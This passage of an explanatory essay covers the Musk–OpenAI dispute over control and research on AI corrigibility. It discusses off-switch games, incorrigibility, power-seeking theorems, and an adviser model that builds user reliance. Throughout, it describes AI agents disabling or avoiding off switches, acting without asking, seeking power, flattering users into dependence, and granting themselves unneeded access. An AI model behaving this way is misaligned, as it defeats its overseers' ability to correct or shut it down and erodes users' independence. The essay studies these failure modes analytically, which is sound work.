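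In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they did not understand why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced them and was why they had not objected to Musk's control earlier.

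Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. They could leave and start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would not pay until they had firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

### What they said about each other's motives

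Musk seems to have given several reasons for wanting control. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says he had suffered in the past from not having it. Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk thought his business experience entitled him to a majority, and that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Brockman also said that Musk intended to decide for himself when to give up control. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Musk's own testimony that he had begun to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the negotiations. He was the largest funder and thought his share of the company should reflect that.

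OpenAI reports that Musk said he didn't care about the shares for himself and only needed the money, $80 billion, for a city on Mars. It is hard to say whether this would count as self-interest, because someone who believes the city would benefit humanity could want the money for the common good, while someone who doesn't would see an expensive personal project.

Musk's lawyers relied on Brockman's private journal to show what he and Altman wanted. In 2017 Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion. One of Musk's lawyers asked why he had not given $29 billion of it to the nonprofit, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

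The most disputed entries date from November 2017. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more seats on its board and promising not to leave for some time. Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because this would be a lie if they set up a company three months later. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt".

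Musk's side read these entries as evidence that the others had deceived him about their plans. OpenAI replied that Brockman was explaining to himself why they should not accept Musk's terms, and that they never accepted them. It quoted another line from the same entry, where Brockman wrote that Sutskever felt it would be wrong to push Musk out. Both sides quoted selectively. Musk's court filing, for example, quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic, but the longer notes of that call show him discussing how to turn it into some kind of company.

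### The lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had taken his donations of about $38 million for a charity and then turned it into a business to enrich themselves. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to award $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that they were in court because Musk "didn't get his way with OpenAI" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

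On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the harms he alleged had to have occurred after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. The court therefore did not decide whether anyone had broken a promise, or why. Musk afterwards repeated his accusation that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and said he would appeal. Savitt called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. xAI's appeal against OpenAI in summer 2026 is part of a separate case about trade secrets.

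### Applying the four tests

The first test is whether people's errors also leave them worse off. Musk gave up a great deal by leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2026) puts the company's value at $852 billion, so a one per cent stake would be worth $8.5 billion. OpenAI says that it offered him shares several times after he left and that he refused them. But in December 2018 he put its chance of remaining relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its resources and management changed dramatically. If he believed this, he would not have thought he was giving up much.

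Sutskever and Brockman also took a risk by turning away their largest funder. They had told him by email that they had the best chance of success together, and had offered to give up their shares and personal control if that would let them work with him. Yet refusing his terms also kept most of the shares and votes out of his hands, and Brockman later became very rich. What each of them did fits both the misplaced-confidence account and the self-interest account.

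Some changes of mind look suspicious on the second test, whether beliefs move with the stakes. In 2016 Musk thought no one person should control AI, and in 2017 he asked for control of a company that hoped to build it. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (a type of company), and two months later he told Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit. But the founders had learned in the meantime how much computers would cost, and according to OpenAI, they had agreed to try raising donations first. The stakes and the evidence changed together, so we can't separate their effects as the researchers did in the lawsuit experiments.

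The third test is whether feedback corrects the error, which we can check only with predictions that turned out right or wrong. Musk thought it would be impossible to raise $10 billion, and OpenAI has since raised more than $100 billion. But it raised that money as a company with investors, whereas his complaint in November 2017 was about how little donors would give. His forecast of 0% also came with a condition, which OpenAI met by greatly increasing its resources.

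The people who turned Musk down were not well calibrated either. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. He also expected OpenAI to solve adversarial examples, images altered to fool a computer, by the end of August. Neither happened. In January 2018 Brockman thought OpenAI was on course to solve AI safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. These are signs of overconfidence about technology, but they don't tell us who would have run OpenAI best, since nobody can observe how it would have done under Musk.

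The fourth test, whether people yield to someone they think better, requires knowing how each founder privately rated the others. Sutskever and Brockman came closest to saying how they did. They told Altman that his answers had always turned out to be "deep and correct" when they were stuck, although they could not fully trust his judgement during the negotiations. They also told Musk that they wanted him as a partner badly enough to let him fire them. But they refused to accept that nobody could remove him, and someone who thought Musk the best available leader could have refused that too.

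## An AI that can be switched off

In a mathematical model of a machine, we can give the machine no wish for control, choose what it believes, and work out whether it still keeps decisions from someone who would make them better. We can't study OpenAI's founders this way, because nobody can look up what they privately thought of each other's judgement or how much each of them liked being in charge.

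*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when an AI would let a person switch it off. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Stuart Russell, one of the researchers, puts it. The paper proposes a machine that aims at whatever a particular person values but is unsure what that is.

### What the machine gains by asking

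Suppose Ruth uses a software agent to arrange work on her own flat. The agent is considering a job whose value to her is *U*, which may be positive or negative. She knows *U*, but the agent doesn't. The agent has three options:

- It can order the job without asking, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the job and wait. If Ruth approves, this yields *U*, and if she switches the agent off, it yields 0.

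The agent picks the option with the highest average value to Ruth, given the probabilities it assigns. Saying that it "believes" or "wants" something here means only that it chooses this way.

If Ruth always judges correctly, she approves when *U* is positive and refuses when it is negative. Asking therefore yields the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0), and is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. An agent that doesn't ask has to choose between ordering the job, worth E[*U*] on average, and switching itself off, worth 0. Its gain from asking is

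Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Δ can't be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than either *U* or 0. If the job looks good on average, the agent would otherwise order it, and Δ equals E[max(−*U*, 0)], the average loss Ruth prevents by refusing bad jobs. If the job looks bad on average, Δ equals E[max(*U*, 0)], the average benefit the agent would miss by switching itself off.

The agent gains nothing from asking Ruth when it is certain of the sign of *U*, even if it has no idea how good or bad the job is. If it is sure that the job is good, it expects her never to refuse, so there is no loss for her to prevent. If it is sure that the job is bad, it expects her never to approve.

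Asking also helps only if Ruth's answer depends on *U*. If she switched the agent off at random, the agent would learn nothing about the job from her refusal.

### How overconfidence changes the result

People sometimes misjudge what they want. Suppose the job is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and Ruth judges wrongly 5% of the time. An agent that knows this expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from ordering the job without asking. It expects 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 from asking Ruth, so it asks.

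The table compares it with two agents that overrate the chance that the job is good.

| Agent's belief that the job is good | Expects from ordering | Expects from asking | What it does | True average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct) | 2.0 | 5.5 | Asks | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.5 | Asks | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Orders | 2.0 |

The last agent keeps control without valuing it, unlike the people in the laboratory who kept decisions partly because they liked deciding for themselves. Out of a hundred such jobs, the agent orders all of them, and 40 turn out badly. If it had asked Ruth each time, she would have approved about 57 good jobs and only two bad ones.

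If the agent believes with probability *p* that the job is good, ordering is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and asking is worth 10(*p* − 0.05), so it orders without asking if *p* is above 0.95. It keeps the decision when it thinks it is more likely than Ruth to be right, the same rule Ruth followed with Tom. An error of 30 percentage points in *p* does no harm here, but one of 39 points leaves Ruth worse off by 3.5 per job.

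We couldn't tell from a single decision that the agent was overconfident. An agent that was right 99% of the time would also order without asking, and Ruth would be better off for it. A record of many jobs would distinguish the two, because the overconfident agent would get about 40 in a hundred wrong and the accurate one about one. If the overconfident agent could learn from those results, it would soon lower its estimate.

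Whether the agent asks Ruth also depends on the kind of mistake she makes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, the chance that the person approves a good action, and the chance that the person refuses a bad one. The most overconfident agent expects Ruth to prevent losses of about 0.1 per job by refusing bad jobs and to lose about 0.5 per job by refusing good ones, so it avoids asking. If her only mistakes were to approve bad jobs, it would always ask.

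Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its gain from asking is

Δ = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *C*,

where *s* is how steeply the chance of approval rises with *U*, on average, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the person overruled it for reasons unrelated to *U*. The first is the value of her answer as information about *U*, which is small if the machine is nearly certain already or the person's answers hardly depend on *U*.

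The researchers concluded that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". Making the agent as unsure as possible would not solve the problem, because it then couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing. In their simulations, agents were most useful when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made them more willing to ask but less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from.

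### When obedience does harm

A machine's judgment is sometimes better than a person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the downside of obedience. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot learns from them what she values. It can then follow each order or do what it predicts she would prefer. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of her does better on average than one that always obeys. It obeys less and less as it learns, and eventually follows only the orders that are best for her.

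This result depends on the robot's model being accurate. Suppose Ruth's agent can compare builders on price and speed but has no way to represent noise. She keeps refusing the cheapest and fastest builder because he starts drilling at six in the morning. The agent can't explain her refusals by price or speed, so it treats them as mistakes and overrules her. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

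The researchers therefore had the robot obey its first ten orders while it checked whether its model could explain them. If the model fitted badly, the robot kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise. The method resembles a calibration test, because the robot checks its judgement against the orders it has received before relying on it.

### A machine with the wrong model of what people value

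A machine can be suitably unsure about the facts but too sure of the formula it uses to value them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which.

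In one case in ten, the programmers made a sign error, so the machine counts the possible loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it calculates a gain of at least 2. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. She can't make up for this, because she can gain at most 2 in any other case.

Adding an off switch that the machine may ignore doesn't help. A shutdown instruction gives the faulty machine evidence about which of the two cases it is in, but it expects to gain by continuing in either case. Its beliefs about the two cases are well calibrated, but it wrongly assigns zero probability to an error in its own formula.

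Carey then considers a machine programmed to obey its off switch. The person orders the safe action and switches the machine off if it disobeys. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can avoid the point at which the switch works, the average is negative again. If the machine is instead rewarded for shutting down, even a working one may switch itself off and do nothing useful. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if much of the rest of the program was wrong.

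### Once the machine has learned enough

Asking helps because the machine lacks information, so it helps less as the machine learns. Suppose Ruth's calibrated agent could disable its off switch, study her emails and past purchases, and then judge jobs correctly 99% of the time. This would be worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 10 = 5.9 per job, compared with 5.5 from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information may have a reason to disable its off switch.

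Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a general obstacle to making machines accept shutdown by keeping them unsure about what people value. A machine that expects to learn this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, finish learning, and then act on its own conclusions. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the example of a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and so needs people only until it has found out the colour.

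If Ruth's agent really learned what she valued, she would gain from its independence. But as it gathered more data, it might become more certain of something false. For example, it might treat whatever she clicks on as what she values, although she often clicks on advertisements for kitchens she hates.

Astral Codex Ten also reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, whose organisation, MIRI, made the objection. Russell argued that a rule for learning human values should be much easier to find than a full description of them, just as it is easier to write a method for calculating square roots than to work out the root of an enormous number mentally. Yudkowsky agreed that the rule would be simpler, but he thought that if it led the machine to the wrong values, the machine would still resist shutdown, even though it had learned those values from people. Russell still maintained that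 the machine would let people switch it off in the end.

An Alignment Forum post argues that updated deference isn't a strong objection to building machines that are unsure of their goals. A comment on the LessWrong copy replies that such machines would still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer once all the evidence is in. Many researchers doubt they can write such a procedure, which is why they want machines to accept correction. The objection therefore seems strongest when people's true values aren't among those the machine considers possible, as in Carey's example. Asking people may still protect them for a while, but only if the machine has no better way to learn first.

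### Private information and unreliable answers

A machine may also have good reason not to ask because it knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. A person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the code for deleting them suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values:

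| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best to approve only if she has version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But if the machine runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, because the person knows that any question is about new code and can answer accordingly.

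Both players in this example want the same thing, reason perfectly and have accurate beliefs, so a machine that avoids the off switch doesn't necessarily value control or have too much confidence in itself. If the machine could tell the person which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues found cases where the machine's best strategy was to ask less often when the person had more information or when limited communication was allowed.

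*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that slight uncertainty about a person's answers can be enough to make a machine act without asking. In its example, a machine must decide whether to book a hotel for Alice. The machine estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 0.9 chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, booking without asking is better. People could easily give misleading answers that often, since they sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

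A machine that could hear Alice's answer and still decide for itself would never expect to do worse by listening. But if 2% of her answers were misleading, it would book the hotel whatever she said. So a machine can want information from people without letting them decide. Neth argues that designers would have to get the machine's starting beliefs about people's preferences right, which may be as hard as specifying those preferences, the task the original proposal was meant to avoid.

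Some machines might even refuse the information. The usual proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises its average result and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Neth adds that correct updating is often too hard to compute exactly, and that an agent that knows it might misinterpret evidence can have good reason to refuse it.

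### What the model leaves out about language models

The machine in the game has a list of possible human preferences and a probability for each. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a decision rule based on such probabilities. Developers train these models by repeatedly adjusting them towards outputs that score better, and Astral Codex Ten notes that this process has no natural place for uncertainty about what people value. Russell replied that future systems might combine such training with methods that are easier to program. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that the first scalable method for machines like the one in the game has so far worked in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

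*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result assumes an AI already trying to maximise what a person values, and that building such an AI is a difficult open problem. A language model that has learned some other goal might resist shutdown no matter how unsure it was about human preferences.

In the game, the machine's confidence also determines what it does, but a language model could say it is 60% sure and act as though it were 99% sure, or the reverse. Training may also affect deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make accepting correction a stable habit. A model with that habit might stop when told to, even if it was wrongly certain it should continue.

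Some recent proposals try to make shutdown independent of the machine's confidence in its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives safety goals strict priority, so that no expected benefit from the task can outweigh them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a separate shutdown command, like an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. The agent that was 99% sure about Ruth's job would then still have to stop when she told it to, but it might keep ordering jobs without asking.

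The original game also has only one decision, and asking takes no time or effort. An agent that carries out a long task may face hundreds of small choices, and each question takes up someone's time. If answering reduced Ruth's payoff by more than 3.5 per job, even the calibrated agent would order without asking. So we can't blame misplaced confidence when a real agent doesn't ask unless we know how much of a burden asking would have been, what the agent had been trained to do, and how often it was right when it seemed sure.

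## Power as a means to almost any goal

Ruth's overconfident agent ordered work without asking because it was wrongly sure that the jobs were good. An agent with perfectly accurate beliefs could also end up in control, if control helped it with its task. Omohundro (2008) argued this in *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he wrote, such a robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do all this only to win at chess, since it can't win while it is switched off and more computing time would improve its play.

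Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced systems "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea, now known as the instrumental convergence thesis, that some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things. The usual examples are survival, resources, information and keeping one's options open.

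The same reasoning applies to people. Ruth could seek the right to sign for the money without liking control or overrating her judgement, because she correctly sees that it would help with almost anything she wants for the building.

### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a formal version of part of this argument. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and ask which actions are best for most goals.

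In a simplified version of their example, a machine can switch itself off, go left to a single room, or go right and then pick one of two rooms. It stays wherever it ends up. A goal is a list of what the four end points are worth. Assigning them the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in every possible order gives 24 goals.

| First step | End points it can reach | Goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 6 of 24 |
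| Go left | 1 | 6 of 24 |
| Go right | 2 | 12 of 24 |

The machine does best by staying on for 18 of the 24 goals, although none of them gives any value to survival as such.

The proof works by swapping values. Suppose that the left room is worth 4 and the two right-hand rooms are worth 3 and 1, so left is better. If we swap the values of the left room and the first right-hand room, right becomes better. Every goal that favours left can be paired in this way with a different goal that favours right. But if the second right-hand room is worth more than the other two, the goal favours right both before and after the swap. So 16 goals favour right and 8 favour left, if we ignore switching off. The same argument works for any other set of values, as long as we count every way of assigning them to the end points.

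Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over possible goals. If the value of each end point is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a position with one end point has a power of 1/2 and a position with two has a power of 2/3. A position with *n* end points has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra end point adds less than the one before.

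The theorem also covers machines that keep moving, provided that the paths open after one choice include a copy of those open after the other. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals that depend on the long-run average, even though most of those goals have nothing to do with the game's score.

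The machine's patience matters because a machine that valued only its next step would compare the two corridors and ignore the rooms beyond them, so it would have no general reason to go right. The theorem also assumes that the machine always finds the best course of action, and that its world is finite and completely observable. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the first assumption to cover many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

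Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient machines would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

### Are goals drawn at random?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real machines from such counts. He criticised them in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which focuses on the theorem of Turner and colleagues.

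One of Thorstad's objections is that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we replace the machine's single "off" state with ten states, which he calls Dreamland, in each of which it harmlessly counts a different kind of sheep. There are now 13 end points, and counting sheep is best for 10 out of 13 goals. If the share of goals is a good guide to behaviour, designers could make machines safe by giving them a Dreamland. If it is not, because a sensible machine would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then "off" being only one state is no reason to expect machines to avoid it.

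He also objects that a machine acts on the goal it has, and that other goals matter only if it could easily have had them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he was never close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

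This seems to me the main weakness of the theorem as a prediction.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose goals at random, but add that it may be hard to specify a goal that gives a machine no reason to seek power in harmful ways. Developers do make mistakes. In one example that Thorstad mentions, a program rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But a goal that is slightly different from the intended one is not a random goal, and the theorem doesn't cover how training produces goals.

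### From useful to pursued

An agent may not pursue power even if it would help with a goal. More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore distinguishes three claims, each harder to establish than the one before: that power would help with most goals, that most agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

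To illustrate, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because what a model writes about an imagined plan may differ from what it does during a task.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Even with randomly chosen desires, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and a bias towards keeping one's present desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

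A small example shows how the bias against chance can arise. A machine can choose room A, room B, or a coin toss that sends it to room C or room D. If we again assign the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in every order, A is best for 8 goals, B for another 8, and the coin toss for only 4. The other 4 goals produce ties. The coin toss does badly because it averages a good room with a worse one.

In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said that an early step that allows more choices later has an advantage, because more plans begin with it. But such a step may also leave more to chance, which counts against it, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case. An attempt to take power may well involve both, since it could open up many options but might also fail.

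### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He describes a position by the outcomes, and chances of outcomes, that an agent could bring about from it. If one position offers everything a second does and something more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first improves on the second in every direction, as extra money might, practically any agent that cares about outcomes will choose it.

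In real choices, most gains in power close off something else. Ruth, for example, gives up her free evenings to do the accounts. Tarsney proves that when neither of two positions offers everything the other does, we may be unable to say which one an agent will probably prefer without knowing something about its goals.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions an agent could be in. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, which gives that outcome a 25% chance. The table shows what each position is worth to two agents that value every outcome at either 0 or 1.

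| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the other agent wants the best chance of the one good outcome. No definition of power that ranks one position above the other would predict both choices.

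The thesis predicts more when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing can be worth more than that to an agent of this kind, and near-absolute power is worth almost as much. If a failed attempt is worth 0, the agent that is hard to please should try for absolute power whenever its chance of success is above 25%. But the easily pleased agent shouldn't take any risk, because it can already get what it wants by ruling out the bad outcome. Tarsney likewise makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good or for whom seeking power has serious downsides. In a world where many powerful agents constrain one another, he thinks the thesis may predict relatively little about their behavior.

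One agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's power to get an outcome depends on the others being unable to prevent it.

### An adviser that can only talk

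In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) avoids the dispute over random goals by giving a machine one specific goal, its user's approval. The machine can only give advice, a kind of restriction known as boxing. Researchers have long proposed boxing because a person can always ignore what a machine tells her.

A person may stop checking an assistant's advice. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, which are usually right. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

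The model represents her reliance by ε, the share of occasions on which she does what the adviser recommends. On the rest, she does what she would have done anyway. After each message, her reliance becomes

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) means that reliance grows more slowly as less independence is left to lose.

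Suppose η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. Someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one message, 37% after five and 54% after ten. Her reliance stops growing when the gain, 0.10(1 − ε), equals the loss, 0.05ε. This happens at ε = 0.10/0.15, so she ends up following the advice two-thirds of the time.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

In the model, an adviser that wants approval can give the most helpful answer, which doesn't change how much the user relies on the adviser, or a slightly less helpful but more engaging one, which increases that reliance. The engaging answer gets less approval now but leads to more later, because a user who relies on the adviser questions its answers less and rates them more highly.

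Oberman uses different numbers for this example. Reliance doesn't fade, and an engaging answer increases it by 1% of the remaining room for growth. Approval rises by the same amount as reliance, but an engaging answer lowers approval by 0.1 in the round when it is given. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. An engaging answer in the first round therefore lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, before discounting.

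| Length of session | Later rounds that benefit | Total discounted gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 14 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 16 rounds | 15 | 0.102 | 0.100 |

The adviser's best policy is never to build the user's reliance in a session of fifteen rounds, but starting to build it becomes worthwhile in a session of sixteen. The first round is the best time to give an engaging answer, because the user has the most independence left to lose and the adviser has the most time to benefit. If such an answer isn't worthwhile in the first round, it won't be in any later round.

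In an endless relationship, an adviser with these numbers would give engaging answers for 64 rounds, until the user followed about 47% of its advice, and then go back to helpful ones. If each round counted only 1% less than the one before, the adviser would keep giving engaging answers until the user followed about 90% of its advice. If each round counted 10% less, it would never start giving them, however long the relationship lasted.

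This assumes that answers which build reliance are less popular at first. If users like flattery immediately, the adviser loses no popularity by building reliance, and even very short sessions don't protect users. Oberman connects the model with research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The exact threshold of fifteen rounds therefore matters less than the point that an adviser with the same goal can behave differently depending on how long users stay with it.

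### What the user loses

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself, whatever an adviser says. Suppose she would always choose a difficult but valuable task if left alone, and the adviser can recommend an easy, worthless one. If she follows its advice 47% of the time, she can be sure of doing the valuable task only 53% of the time. A kind adviser might always recommend the valuable task, and then she would lose nothing in practice, though she would still depend on its kindness.

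A safety check before release could miss this, because reliance starts low and grows afterwards. Checking single messages may not help either, since a message can build reliance while recommending what the user would have done anyway. Wiping the adviser's memory at short intervals can remove its reason to build reliance, if the user's reliance resets too. A fixed limit on the adviser's influence protects the user's remaining independence. Neither measure undoes past decisions, such as a bad ten-year contract Ruth has already signed, and both take away some of the benefits of a good adviser.

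The model leaves out a common way of using advice, which is to learn from it without following it. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but in the model she can only follow the advice or ignore it. The model also leaves out that people can lose skills they don't practice, which could make her more dependent even on an adviser with no interest in her approval.

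### Does reliance grow in practice?

The growth rates in these examples are assumptions, not estimates from real users. Oberman cites *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of real conversations with language models, as evidence of measurable deference. This supports the model's starting point, that some people let an AI's advice direct them. But the same level of deference could be rising, steady or falling, so this evidence doesn't confirm the equation.

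To test the equation, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record how often they overrule bad advice. A rise in deference across all users could mean that newer users are more trusting than earlier ones. Randomly assigning some people to an assistant that remembers them and others to one that doesn't would help show whether a long relationship causes deference to grow.

Growing reliance can also be sensible. If Ruth is right about builders 60% of the time and an AI adviser is right 75% of the time, she should follow its advice more as she learns this. The adviser then gains influence by being useful, even if it never tries to make her rely on it. Her reliance becomes a problem if the adviser is right only 55% of the time about unusual roofs and she, having stopped checking, follows its advice there too. She is then too confident in the adviser's judgement rather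 than in her own.

### Telling a means from a mistake

Someone who seeks control as a means to an end may look overconfident when she isn't. Suppose Ruth knows that Tom is better at choosing builders, but he wants the cheapest roof and she wants one that lasts. She may keep the decision because he would use his skill for a different purpose. On the fourth test, whether people yield to someone they think is better at the task, she would appear to value control for its own sake. To find out whether she does, we would have to see whether she yields to someone who is better at choosing builders and also wants a lasting roof.

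Feedback about her accuracy wouldn't change her behaviour either, because she has made no mistake about it. But she should give up control once it no longer helps with the roof.

Researchers could look for a similar change in Oberman's adviser by shortening the sessions from sixteen rounds to fifteen. If the adviser builds reliance only to earn approval later, it should stop doing so in the shorter sessions, but if it pushes its recommendations because it wrongly rates them above the user's own ideas, it should push just as hard.

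## AI agents that took more access than their task needed

Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to pay one builder's invoice, and the agent also gives itself permanent access to the repair fund. The agent may have done this because it has a drive for power, meaning that it gathers access whether or not a task calls for it. It may have taken the access as a means to finish the task, if the payment kept failing without it. It may have misread an unclear instruction, such as "sort out the builder". Or it may have been overconfident that Ruth would allow this.

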